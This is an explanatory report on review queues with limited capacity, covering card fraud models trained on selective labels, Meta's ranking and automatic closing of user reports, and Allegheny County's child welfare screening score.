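The third row shows a hypothetical model that learns from the true labels of all recent payments, which no company could obtain in time. It had the best AUROC but found fewer frauds in the top 100 than a model trained only on investigated cards. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that a model learns to rank the riskiest payments better from other risky payments than from many ordinary ones. This is a good reason to learn mostly from investigated alerts, at least while fraud patterns change little from week to week.

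Despite these gains, much of the fraud went undetected. In a test on the 2013–14 data with a 15-day delay, the averaged models had a normalised score of 0.40 with 100 checks a day and 0.48 with 300. Even with enough staff for 300 checks a day, investigators would have found less than half of what a perfect ranking could have shown them.

Fraud also changes over time. When the researchers joined months from different periods to create a sudden change, precision fell by 7.7% for the averaged models and by 12.5% for the model using only delayed labels. As further evidence of change, they compared a model they retrained daily with one they never retrained. With a 15-day delay, the retrained model's figure was 24 fraudulent cards per 100 in both 2013–14 and 2014–15, against 20 and 23 for the other model. One would expect this result if fraud were changing, but the researchers write that the model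 they never retrained did better, which appears to be a slip.

### How a new kind of fraud stays hidden

The investigators' findings are selective labels, covering only cards that the model ranked highly, so a kind of fraud that starts with a low score can stay hidden. Suppose investigators check 100 cards a day out of 100,000, and for now their findings are the only labels. Criminals then start using stolen cards to buy gift cards online, a type of purchase to which the model gives low scores.

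| Type of purchase | Cards a day | Model's fraud estimate | Actual fraud rate | Cards checked | Frauds found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics from abroad | 80 | 50% | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| Many purchases in an hour | 100 | 20% | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Online gift cards | 200 | 1% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 99,620 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

Investigators find 44 frauds a day, the same number as before the new fraud began. Precision at k stays at 44%, while recall at k falls from 61% to 23%. If the model's estimate for gift cards were accurate, all 100 checks would go to them and investigators would find 60 frauds. But the model receives no labels for gift cards, so retraining leaves its estimate at 1% and the ranking doesn't change. After 30 days, criminals have used 3,600 cards in this way.

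Importance weighting, a standard correction for unrepresentative data, gives more weight to the kinds of case that the selection made scarce. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried it on the investigators' labels, the number of fraudulent cards per 100 checked fell from 32 to 26 in 2014–15. They attribute the drop to the weights, which were lowest for the payments most likely to be fraudulent. They also had to use a different version of the learning algorithm, which may explain part of the drop. In the gift-card example, the correction couldn't work because there are no labelled gift-card purchases to give more weight to.

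Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study the same problem in insurance claims. They prove that an insurer can update its fraud model as if it had picked the claims at random, if the model has the right mathematical form and selection depends only on past findings. Even then, the data may not contain enough information. In their simulations, always investigating the claims with the highest predicted risk could prevent the model from learning the true relationship between a claim's features and fraud, however many claims the insurer investigated.

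Selective labels can also make a model look better in tests than it is. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that analyse company data, includes a simulated delivery firm with 308 couriers whom its risk software had warned but never deactivated. The task is to identify which of them steal orders. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used the firm's earlier deactivations and confirmed theft cases as labels. Its AUROC of 0.932 measures agreement with past enforcement, a record that the benchmark's account calls "reliable in one direction only". The instructions had recommended this record, and Astra's note described the labels as proxies, so the example is weak evidence about the model's judgement, but it does show that a high score against incomplete labels can mean little.

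### What complaints reveal

Card fraud detection has an advantage over many other uses of ranked queues, because victims can spot fraudulent payments on their statements and dispute them. Each dispute gives the company a label that doesn't depend on the model's ranking. Money laundering rarely produces such a complaint, since the customer who moves the money has no reason to report it.

In the example, suppose 90 of the 120 gift-card victims each day dispute the payment, and the company waits a month before using the labels. The recorded fraud rate for gift cards then rises to 45%. This is below the true 60%, because the company counts the other 30 cases as genuine, but it exceeds the 20% category's rate. The 20 checks that used to find four frauds in that category now go to gift cards and find 12, which raises the estimate further.

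The correction fails if few victims complain, perhaps because the thefts are small. With six disputes a day instead of 90, the recorded rate is only 3%. The other 114 frauds enter the training data as genuine payments, and gift cards stay below the cutoff.

Delay in getting labels also matters. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, the hypothetical model with every label from the past week found 30 fraudulent cards per 100 checks in 2014–15, compared with 25 for the model whose labels were a week old. The company also learns little from disputes about payments that the blocking rules refused. A refused payment never appears on a statement, so the company may not learn that it was genuine unless the customer calls to ask why the card didn't work.

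### Spending some checks below the cutoff

A company could find new fraud sooner by using some of its checks on lower-ranked payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this unrealistic. Each such check replaces one on a higher-ranked payment, and they expected that requests to check possibly genuine payments just to gain information "would be ignored".

In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues nevertheless tested it on 12 million payments over 60 days from the payment processor Worldline. Investigators could check 100 cards a day, a limit based on cost and how the work was organised. The researchers reserved five of those checks for exploration, which they thought Worldline could reasonably ask of its staff.

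Choosing those five at random gave significantly lower precision than always checking the highest-ranked payments. Choosing payments with a fraud score near 50%, where the model was least certain, didn't beat checking the highest-ranked ones either. The best method required no extra checks. Each day, the researchers picked 1,000 unchecked payments at random and labelled them genuine, which improved precision by 5.84%. Since only about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, about two of those 1,000 labels would have been wrong.

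This method gives the model a better picture of ordinary payments, but it can't reveal an unknown kind of fraud, because any new frauds in the sample are treated as genuine payments. The poor result for random checks is unsurprising, since five a day for 60 days makes 300 checks, which would be expected to find less than one fraud at a fraud rate of 0.2%. The experiment shows that a few purely random checks aren't worthwhile over two months, but it doesn't settle whether better-chosen checks would be.

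Revelas and colleagues propose drawing cases at random in proportion to their predicted risk. High-risk cases still get most of the attention, but every case has some chance of review. In their simulations, a model trained this way appeared to learn the true relationship.

The gift-card example shows why the method of drawing matters. Suppose investigators check the top 95 cards and draw the other five from the remaining cards. If every remaining card has the same chance of being drawn, they will find a gift-card fraud about once every 167 days. If the chance is proportional to the model's estimate, they will find one about every five days, and the total found will fall only slightly, from 44 frauds a day to 43.8. This method depends on the model already giving gift cards a slightly higher estimate than ordinary purchases. If it had rated them at 0.01%, the same as ordinary purchases, the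 wait would be about 450 days, longer than with equal chances.

### Random audits of automatic decisions

A company can also use random checks to measure how often its automatic decisions are wrong. It can ask a random sample of customers whether they made the payments it approved. It could also let through a small random share of the payments its software would refuse and see whether anyone disputes them, although it would have to bear the cost of any fraud.

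*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) makes such audits a condition of automation. The software may approve or refuse payments in a given range of scores only if recent random audits show that its error rate there is below a set limit. All other payments go to an analyst, so a low score is no longer enough to let a payment through without review.

The number of audits depends on how rare the errors must be. If the audits find no errors at all, the minimum is:

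audits needed = ln(accepted chance of a false pass) ÷ ln(1 − error limit)

For a single test with a 5% chance of a false pass, 149 clean audits are enough to support an error limit of 2%, but a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. At ten audits a day, that would take about 300 days, and the fraud may have changed by then. Deng also proves that no collection of past audits can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast fraud changes, and the company has to choose that assumption itself.

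One day from Deng's test on a public dataset of online payments shows how the rule works. The system had 6,643 completed audits with 85 errors, a rate of 1.28%. Allowing for chance, the upper estimate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the software could approve the lowest-scoring payments. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and sent the other 490 to analysts. Another 308 random audits brought the total to 798 reviews, or 24.4% of all payments. The actual fraud rate among the approved payments was 1.48%.

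Audits take up the analyst time that automation is meant to save. In that dataset, with labels arriving after three days, people had to review 27.0% of payments at an audit rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, and 37.6% at 30%. The software needed enough audits to gather evidence for approving payments, but past a certain point additional audits took more time than they saved.

Chance can matter a lot when fraud is rare. In a second dataset, covering two days of European card payments, the share of payments that the software could handle ranged from about 33% to 96%, depending on which payments the random audits included. The audits never provided enough evidence in either dataset to let the software refuse payments automatically.

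Deng simulated both the audits and the delays, so these results don't show how a live system would perform. Reviewing 23.2% of 177,000 payments would also take about 41,000 reviews a day, while the investigators at Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' partner could check only 100 cards. A company with so few staff could still use small random audits to estimate what it misses, but it couldn't hold back every payment for which it lacked evidence.

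### Assigning cases to analysts

"Learning to defer" methods aim to make better use of the available reviews by assigning each case to software or a person, and sometimes to a specific person. They need records of many people's decisions, which companies rarely publish, so Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) created *FiFAR*, a dataset with 50 simulated fraud analysts who review applications to open bank accounts.

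The analysts differ in skill and in how closely they follow the model's score. Some are more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. Each can handle only a limited number of cases per batch, because today's applications can't wait until an analyst has spare time next week. For example, if 20% of a batch of 5,000 applications goes to 50 analysts, each receives 20 cases on average. In some versions of the dataset, these limits vary between analysts or some analysts are absent. The dataset provides 300 test scenarios in all.

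Alves and colleagues describe the usual practice as sending the highest-scoring applications to randomly chosen analysts and accepting the rest automatically. They test assigning applications based on each analyst's strengths and limits instead. This could improve the detection rate and reduce unfair rejections, but neither this nor better training for reviewers can catch a fraud that scores below the cutoff.

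Deng's approach does change which cases people see, because it sends them every case where there is too little evidence to trust the software. A company could also raise k by making each investigation quicker. *FAA Framework* (2025) proposes using large language models to analyse transactions and help resolve fraud alerts. If this works, the same staff could check more cards each day. The accuracy of those investigations would also matter more, since a wrong finding becomes a wrong label the next time the company trains its model.

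## Meta: which posts reach a human moderator

Users of Facebook and Instagram can report posts that the software has missed. But Meta, which owns both platforms, ranks these reports together with the posts its software flags, and closes some reports before anyone has read them.

Meta's staff could not read every post. From April to June 2023, Meta had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion Facebook posts a month, according to company figures cited by Lykouris and Weng, or about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer.

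### The route of a post or report

When someone uploads an image, Meta's software compares it with banks of images that reviewers have already judged to break the rules, and removes any match. Other programs, called classifiers, estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Two Facebook directors, King and Gotimer, wrote in *How We Review Content* (August 2020) that the software may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and ranks less certain posts for review. Posts that users report go into the same ranking.

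In guidance it updated in November 2024, Meta described the three ranking factors: severity (how likely a post is to lead to harm, online or offline), virality (how quickly people are sharing it), and how likely it is to break the rules. Each reviewer has a queue of posts to judge, and posts that need more context go to people with the right language and subject knowledge, according to Meta's *How review teams work*.

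A report can end without human review in several ways. The software may analyse the post and leave it up, or Meta may drop the report as a duplicate of another one about the same post. The report can also expire. Meta told the Oversight Board, an appeals body it created in 2020, that it can close a report automatically if nobody reviews it within 48 hours and the software doesn't detect "a high likelihood of a violation". The Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) quotes the rule, which exempts only child sexual abuse material.

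This rule combines a risk threshold with something close to a fixed cap. Reports about posts above a certain likelihood of violation stay open, while all others expire if reviewers don't reach them within 48 hours. This formalises the expiry that happens in any overloaded queue. For posts below the threshold, k is the number that reviewers can get through in 48 hours. As Meta worded it, the threshold concerns only likelihood, so a report about a very harmful post can expire if the software doesn't recognise what is wrong with it.

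When a report expires, the post stays up by default. When Meta closes an appeal automatically, its earlier decision stands, whichever way it went. In one of the two cases in the 2024 decision, the software had removed an AI-generated nude image of an American public figure because it matched a banked image. Meta then closed the appeal of the user who had posted it. The Board agreed with the removal, but a user with a good case could have had an appeal closed in the same way. (EU rules on complaints to platforms, which come up with the SCHUFA judgment below, limit such automation.)

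### What Meta has said about human review

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Facebook warned that it was short of moderators and that some posts flagged by users would get no human review. In August, King and Gotimer wrote that reviewers would be less likely to see low-severity reports about posts that few people were viewing or sharing. They presented this as a lasting change that would give reviewers more time for appeals and for checking the software.

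Later in 2020, when Facebook switched to machine learning to order its queue, product manager Ryan Barnes told reporters that "all content violations will still receive some substantial human review", according to the Business Standard's *Facebook using artificial intelligence to sort content for quicker moderation*.

Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* reported in June 2023 that Facebook was still leaving some flagged posts unreviewed. Facebook told users that, because of a high volume of reports, "we weren't able to review your report this time". Meta declined to say how many reports went without human review. The Axios reporter had flagged several anti-transgender comments on her own post, and Facebook had removed none of them. After she contacted its press office, Facebook removed all but three, and the removed comments included at least one that it had told her it wasn't reviewing.

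Barnes's sentence is consistent with this only if read narrowly. If "all content violations" meant every category of violation, a category could get plenty of human review while many individual posts got none. The sentence also referred to violations rather than reports, and a post that nobody reviews is never recorded as a violation. But most people would have read it as a promise about individual posts, and on that reading Meta did not keep it.

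### How several scores become one order

Makhijani and colleagues, whose queue simulator QUEST was discussed earlier, also describe how Facebook assigned work to its reviewers in 2021. Each job was a task to review one piece of content. A user report or a classifier could create a job, and several jobs could concern the same post. Jobs were sorted into queues by language, region and suspected violation, and reviewers took the highest-priority job from the queues they had the skills to handle.

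Because of this structure, the platform has many cutoffs. Only reviewers who read Polish can assess a Polish hate speech report, so they may never reach it, even if an English report with the same score would have been reviewed. Facebook used QUEST to estimate how changes in staffing or routing would affect such queues. It couldn't easily test these changes on the live system, because hiring is hard to reverse and a trial on one queue can affect others that share its reviewers.

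Before a platform can rank jobs from different classifiers, it has to calibrate their scores. Calibrating a score means converting it into the share of posts with that score that break the rules. Suppose a hate speech classifier gives a post 0.9, but reviewers find violations in only 30% of posts with that score. A nudity classifier gives another post 0.6, and 60% of posts with that score break the rules. If each post is about to get 1,000 views, multiplying the raw scores by views puts the hate speech post first, by 900 to 600. Using the calibrated scores puts it second, by 300 to 600.

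A post may also break more than one rule. One way to score such a post is to multiply the calibrated probability of each violation by its severity and add the results. A post with a moderate chance of being hate speech and a moderate chance of encouraging suicide could then outrank a post with only one of these problems.

Calibration relies on reviewers' past decisions, which are selective labels. Reviewers see few posts that score low or are in languages few of them read, so estimates for those posts are the least reliable. Reviewers also make mistakes. Makhijani and colleagues mention CLARA, a Facebook system that combines several reviewers' decisions and estimates how often they wrongly clear or condemn a post.

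The simulator also helped Facebook study how much content to send to human reviewers to check its classifiers. In one simulation, a program periodically searched for posts to check based on their content type, their views so far and whether their violation score was below a set threshold. This resembles below-threshold testing, but if the program required a minimum number of views, it would have missed harmful posts that few people had seen.

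### Why a severe post can rank low

Makhijani and colleagues measure the importance of a review by the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes. They suggest that a simple version might use a post's predicted views, its severity and the time needed to review it. Since nobody knows the true severity before the review, a ranking also needs the likelihood of a violation. A simple formula with all four is:

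priority = likelihood × expected views × severity ÷ review time

Meta has not made its actual weights clear, so the numbers below are invented. Reviewers have four minutes left before the reports expire.

| Reported post | Likelihood | Expected views | Severity | Minutes to review | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake prize giveaway | 0.5 | 40,000 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Insult to a famous footballer | 0.3 | 50,000 | 2 | 2 | 15,000 |
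| Counterfeit trainers for sale | 0.6 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 6,000 |
| Fake nude image of a private woman | 0.5 | 300 | 10 | 3 | 500 |

The first three reviews use up the four minutes, and the report about the fake nude expires. Multiplying likelihood by expected views gives the image 150 expected violating views, compared with 6,000 for the trainers. A severity weight of 10 is far too small to close that gap. Because the reviewer also needs longer to work out whether the woman agreed to the picture, the image would need a severity weight above 120 to outrank the trainers.

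The order is still right by the measure it uses. A reviewer could review both the insult and the trainers, which together account for 21,000 expected violating views, in the three minutes needed for the nude image.

A post's expected views also change while it waits for review. Facebook had a separate system that predicted a post's popularity from its early growth and other features. A platform that uses such forecasts has to update them as the post spreads or fades.

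### Reports that Meta closed

The Oversight Board's decisions show what happened to some of the posts that reviewers never reached. The Board can order Meta to remove or restore a post and can make recommendations, which Meta must answer but doesn't have to follow. The Board chooses its cases from the appeals it receives, so these cases don't show how often Meta wrongly closes a report.

The other case in the 2024 decision concerned an AI-generated image on Instagram of a nude woman who resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta closed it automatically, and later closed the user's appeal the same way. Under the 48-hour rule, this means the software had not rated a violation as highly likely, even though the account described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women. After the Board selected the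 case, Meta acknowledged its mistake and removed the post.

Meta had not added this image to its banks either, so the software wouldn't have caught new copies. It had banked the image of the American because news reports showed such pictures were circulating, and it found no similar reports about the Indian image. The Board pointed out that this signal would not help private individuals, who rarely appear in the news. It recommended clearer wording and a new rule under which evidence of AI generation or manipulation would count as a sign that the person had not consented. It was also concerned about automatic closing, which it said required careful risk assessment, but it didn't have enough information to make a recommendation.

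The Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* concerns a Facebook post from April 2023. It showed a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that "hang themselves" and the words "spring cleaning". The post had fewer than 50 reactions. Eleven users reported it 12 times over two months. Meta's software closed 10 of the reports, for reasons that included low severity and virality scores.

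Two reports reached reviewers, both under the rule on suicide, and both reviewers found no violation. A third reviewer agreed on appeal. No reviewer received any of the reports or appeals made under the hate speech rule. The appeals were not sent to reviewers because Meta treated them as duplicates. Meta said its reviewers could act on violations outside their assigned subject, but these reviewers did not. When the Board took the case, Meta found that the post broke both rules, removed it and disabled the author's account for this and earlier violations.

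The Board recommended that Meta state explicitly that its suicide rule protects groups as well as individuals, and that it tell reviewers that a flag can stand for a group of people. It also noted that the author's profile included the words "I am a transphobe", which the software could have used to score severity. The digital rights group EFF told the Board that failures to prioritise such content were common and had worsened when Meta cut its moderation workforce during the pandemic. In this case, three people saw the post and misjudged it, so more review would not have been enough.

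Another Oversight Board decision concerns a post from Iraq with a photograph of a Syrian activist. The post had been up for nearly two years when a user reported it three times in February 2023, under the rule on violence and incitement. Nobody reviewed the reports within 48 hours, and Meta closed them. The company told the Board it prioritised posts by signals such as virality and the severity of the type of violation. After the Board selected the case, Meta found that the post broke its bullying and harassment rule and removed it.

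This post had about 20,000 views. Even spread evenly over two years, that would be about 27 views a day, or 55 in the 48 hours before a report expired. A formula based on expected views would have ranked it very low, although far more people had seen it than would ever see the private woman's picture in the invented example.

The most recent case, the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, shows that the same thing was still happening in late 2025. That September, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day, a system that searches for harmful posts likely to go viral flagged the video. Two users reported it a few days later, and one of them appealed. Meta didn't prioritise the flag, the reports or the appeal for review. The user who appealed told the Board that someone had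 made the video with AI to impersonate a friend, who had since closed her account.

Meta's specialists looked at the video only after the Board raised it. They left it up but restricted it to adults. They had no sign that the woman was real, since she hadn't reported it herself, and Meta said the video would have been a violation if she had. The Board disagreed and ordered its removal. It recommended that Meta treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as a sign that the person had not consented, add it as a category on reporting forms worldwide, and let users name trusted friends or relatives who could report on their behalf.

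The Board's recommendations in the 2024 decision, the Polish case and the 2025 video case would change the rules, the signals and the reporting forms. Some could move such posts up the queue or help reviewers judge them, but none would require Meta to hire more reviewers or keep reports open beyond 48 hours.

Under Meta's general rule, a report that went unreviewed for 48 hours was closed and the post stayed up. Some governments have reversed this default for intimate images. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified. But a platform that lacks time to check each notice may also remove images that people shared by consent.

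### What the ranking gains and loses

The main argument for Meta's order is that each review prevents more views of harmful content. Meta says its reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts users had reported, many of which were mild or clearly within the rules. Ranking by harm and reach puts more of that time into posts that could hurt many people, and in Meta's view it also gives the software more useful labels to learn from.

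Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, says in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) that a service with finite review capacity must choose between stopping many people from seeing something mildly harmful and stopping fewer people from seeing something very harmful. Ofcom adds that hiring more moderators eases this conflict but brings diminishing returns, because with a good ranking, the posts left for the extra staff are progressively less harmful.

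That last point assumes that the ranking measures harm correctly, and the Board's cases give three reasons to doubt this.

Views are a poor measure of harm to a private person. A fake nude picture of a woman seen by 300 people in her town may harm her more than one seen by a million strangers would harm a celebrity. Experts told the Board in the 2025 video case that even non-explicit images of a woman can lead to forced marriage or violence in some conservative communities.

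The software is also less reliable in some languages and contexts. The Polish post made its threat through a pun and a flag, which both the scoring system and the reviewers misread. Until recently, Meta's AI systems covered about 80 languages. The severity and likelihood scores that could move a post with few viewers up the queue are therefore likely to be least accurate for users who write in less common languages.

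And some harm builds up slowly. Meta's virality factor measures how quickly people are sharing a post, so it gives little weight to an old post that people keep finding, such as the one from Iraq, even if the post's total audience is large.

Prevalence, Meta's main public statistic, shares the first of these weaknesses. It is the share of all content views that are of violating content, and it was 0.10% to 0.11% for hate speech on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020. A violating post with a million views raises prevalence more than 3,000 times as much as one with 300 views. Meta could therefore improve its prevalence figure while leaving more private victims without review. Ofcom notes that experts have asked platforms to publish how concentrated exposure to violating content is in particular groups, which might reveal such a pattern.

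### Choosing which posts to admit to the queue

Meta's factors favour posts that are likely to break the rules. Lykouris and Weng, whose queue-dependent rule appeared earlier, instead value a review by the loss to expect if the software makes the better of its two choices, keeping or removing:

value of a review = the smaller of (expected harm from keeping, expected loss from removing) × the post's lifetime

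Suppose half the posts of one type each do 10 units of harm an hour, and the other half are each worth 10 units an hour to readers. If the software keeps them all, they do an average of 5 units of harm an hour per post. If it removes them all, readers lose an average of 5 units of value an hour per post. Either way, the loss over a 20-hour lifetime is 100 units per post. Now suppose 95% of the posts of a second type are harmful. Removing them all loses only 0.5 units an hour per post, or 10 over 20 hours. A review is therefore worth ten times as much for a post of the first type, although a post of the second type is almost twice as likely to be harmful.

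The rule then weights this value and compares the result with the number of similar posts already waiting. With a weight of 0.1, it would admit a post of the first type whenever fewer than ten were waiting, and a post of the second type only if none were.

In practice, the software has to learn these harms from reviewed posts, so it has the same problem as the fraud model that learned only from investigated cards. A common remedy is to assign an unfamiliar type of post the highest review value consistent with the data, so that reviewers see some examples. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough, because it accounts only for a review's effect on that post and not for how the resulting label would improve later decisions. They add a second queue for posts whose labels would be especially informative. It holds at most one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first.

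This could help with the fake nude image if the classifier can't tell whether the woman consented, because uncertainty raises the value of a review. But the platform still has to put a number on the harm, and if it measures harm by views, the image stays below the cutoff.

### Fewer outside reviewers and more AI

In January 2025, Meta said that it would end its US programme of outside fact-checkers and focus its automated detection on illegal and high-severity violations. For less severe violations, it would wait for a user to report a post before acting. How Meta handles reports now matters more, because a report is often the only way for a less severe violation to reach the queue, and reviewers are least likely to see low-severity reports.

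In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years, including against scams and illegal content. RTÉ reported that as Meta did so, it would rely less on the outside companies that employ many of the people who review posts. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these companies and says that the new tools use large language models.

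Meta said it would deploy the AI systems once they consistently outperformed its current methods, according to San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*. It also said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to deploy them. People would still make the most complex and high-impact decisions. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* gives account appeals and reports to law enforcement as examples.

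The company's evidence so far comes from its own early tests. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* quotes Meta's claim that the systems found twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. These results cover only one kind of violation, and the systems may have found more partly because software can read more posts than people can. Meta would need similar results for coded hate speech or impersonation, where the Board found that reviewers and specialists had made mistakes, to support replacing reviewers there.

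If the systems work as Meta hopes, software could assess every report before it expires, even with a shortage of reviewers. Human attention would still be limited, because there would be fewer reviewers, and Meta would have to determine which decisions are complex enough to send to them. Better software alone would not have settled the case of the 2025 video, because the fact that mattered, that the woman was real and had not consented, came from her friend's appeal.

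## Allegheny County: a risk score at the child welfare hotline

Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, consider every report, whatever score a computer model gives the family. Reports to Meta, by contrast, can expire before anyone reads them. The county includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. It can't send a caseworker to every family, so review capacity, k, is the number of investigations, and people decide which families get one.

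### From report to investigation

Pennsylvania law sorts reports into two kinds. Child protective services reports allege physical, sexual or other abuse, and the county must investigate all of them. General protective services reports concern risks such as neglect, truancy or drug use by parents, and the county may close them without an investigation. These made up 79% of reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The score is used only in decisions about general protective services reports.

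A call screener takes each report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to screen it in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without investigation). A supervisor makes the final decision. According to the manuscript *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an average of 14 screeners a day shared about 42 reports between 2017 and 2022, or about three each. That workload left time to consider every report.

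An investigation takes much longer. The caseworker visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and has up to 60 days to decide whether the family needs services. If the county screens a report out, by default no caseworker investigates, though staff may offer the family other help.

Limited capacity affected these decisions before the county had a model. At the end of 2014, a change in state law broadened the definition of abuse and required more kinds of people to report it. The number of reports rose and the share that the county investigated fell, as one would expect if the number of investigations was capped. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) later assessed the model against goals that included keeping a "reasonable workload".

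### What the score estimates

The county introduced the model, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in August 2016. It estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years if the county investigates the report. It uses records about everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court and jail records, dealings with other county services, and birth records. It does not use race as an input.

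The first version also estimated the chance of another report about the same child. According to an April 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the developers later dropped this estimate because a new report can reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

Scores run from 1 to 20, and each originally stood for one of twenty equal-sized groups, ranked from lowest to highest risk. The model scores every child in the household, but the screener sees only the highest score. A family with several children therefore has more chances of a high score, which may be one reason the median report in the workload manuscript scored 15 rather than about 10.

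Before 2016, screeners could consult the same records but had little guidance on how to weigh them. According to the department's summary, they screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. If "risk" here means the score the model would have given, these figures show how often screeners' decisions differed from the model's scores, not how often the screeners were wrong.

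### Protocols that preset the answer

The software preselects "screen in" for reports under the high-risk protocol and "screen out" for those under the low-risk protocol. For these reports, the screener sees a message naming the protocol instead of a score. For all other reports, the screener sees the score and the software preselects nothing.

Supervisors can override either preset. A supervisor must explicitly approve screening out a high-risk report, but not screening in a low-risk one (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

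The model and the protocols have changed several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The first version starts, and gives a score only if the county already has a record of a child on the report |
| December 2016 | The model also scores families in which only an adult has a county record |
| November 2018 | Developers recalculate the model's weights with LASSO, a statistical method that discards weak predictors |
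| January 2019 | Developers adjust the model after a change in the available data |
| July 2019 | Version 3 starts |
| 26 October 2019 | The county changes which children the low-risk protocol covers |

The first version gave no score to the many newborns and infants who had no county record of their own, even if their parents had long records. The December 2016 change fixed this gap, which was serious because newborns and infants have the highest rates of maltreatment and death.

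The score needed for a preset screen-in has stayed at about 18. The 2019 evaluation summary gives the original threshold as "above 18", while the department's 2024 summary gives it as 18 or higher. By April 2024, the high-risk protocol covered scores of 18 to 20 if at least one child was under 16.

The limits for a preset screen-out have moved further. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a rule that applied to scores below 11 when no child was under 12, and that at first covered only 4% of reports. By April 2024, the rule covered scores of 1 to 12 when every child was at least seven. The software would now preselect "screen out" for a family with a score of 12 whose only child is eight, which had no preset answer under the older rule. The change of October 2019 may have introduced the wider limits, but the workload manuscript, also from 2024, still gives limits close to the older ones.

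### How often people departed from the preset

From December 2016 to November 2018, staff agreed with the preset screen-in for 61% of the reports that had one. They didn't follow it for the other 39%, though following it was easier. In an earlier study that the department cites, Chouldechova and colleagues (2018) found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of these presets. The department doesn't explain the difference, which may come from the period each figure covers.

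During the first year, a technical fault caused the software to display some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to examine whether staff notice errors, comparing their decisions with both the displayed and the correct scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones.

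This is good evidence that staff did not simply follow the score. But they had the caller's account and access to the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. They would find it harder to notice a problem if the software calculated the score correctly from misleading records, because checking those records would seem to confirm the score.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises interviews in which Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that some screeners felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Screeners didn't know which data the model used or how it weighed them. Some ran it again with slightly different details to work out what raised the score.

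### Who moved the cutoff when work piled up

The model does not account for how busy the agency is. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the people screening reports do, using 64,870 reports from January 2017 to November 2022. It is a working paper with two versions, a January 2024 draft and a later manuscript. Two of the draft's authors work for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, and the later manuscript cites that department's documentation as coming from its partner agency.

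The researchers related each decision to the agency's workload that day, while holding constant the score, the type of allegation, the family's characteristics and the individual screener. The more families the agency was already serving, the less likely supervisors were to screen in a new report. The later manuscript's estimates can be written as:

change in log-odds of screening in = 0.123 × change in score − 0.0028 × change in open cases

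The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of screening a report in divided by the chance of screening it out. With 100 more open cases, it falls by 0.28, as much as if the score were 2.3 points lower. A report that had an even chance of an investigation would then have a 43% chance. The January draft, which used all 64,870 reports, implies a similar figure of 2.6 points, while the later main analysis used 40,647. The score stayed the same, but the county's staff adjusted the cutoff to the workload, so supervisors treated a report scoring 16 at a busy time roughly like one scoring 14 at a quieter time.

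The researchers also examined how often decisions departed from the score. In the later manuscript, they counted a decision as a departure if supervisors screened out a report that scored 15 or more, or screened in one that scored less. By this measure, 36% of decisions were departures. But the researchers chose the threshold of 15 themselves. The county had no rule at that score, so a supervisor who screened in a report with a score of 14 hadn't overridden anything. The January draft used two thresholds instead and did not count decisions on the scores between them.

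Tang and colleagues report that departures were most common when the workload was light or heavy. They conclude that staff admitted more low-risk reports when the workload was light and rejected more high-risk ones when it was heavy. In the later manuscript, this U-shaped pattern appears for open cases but not for active investigations, where the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

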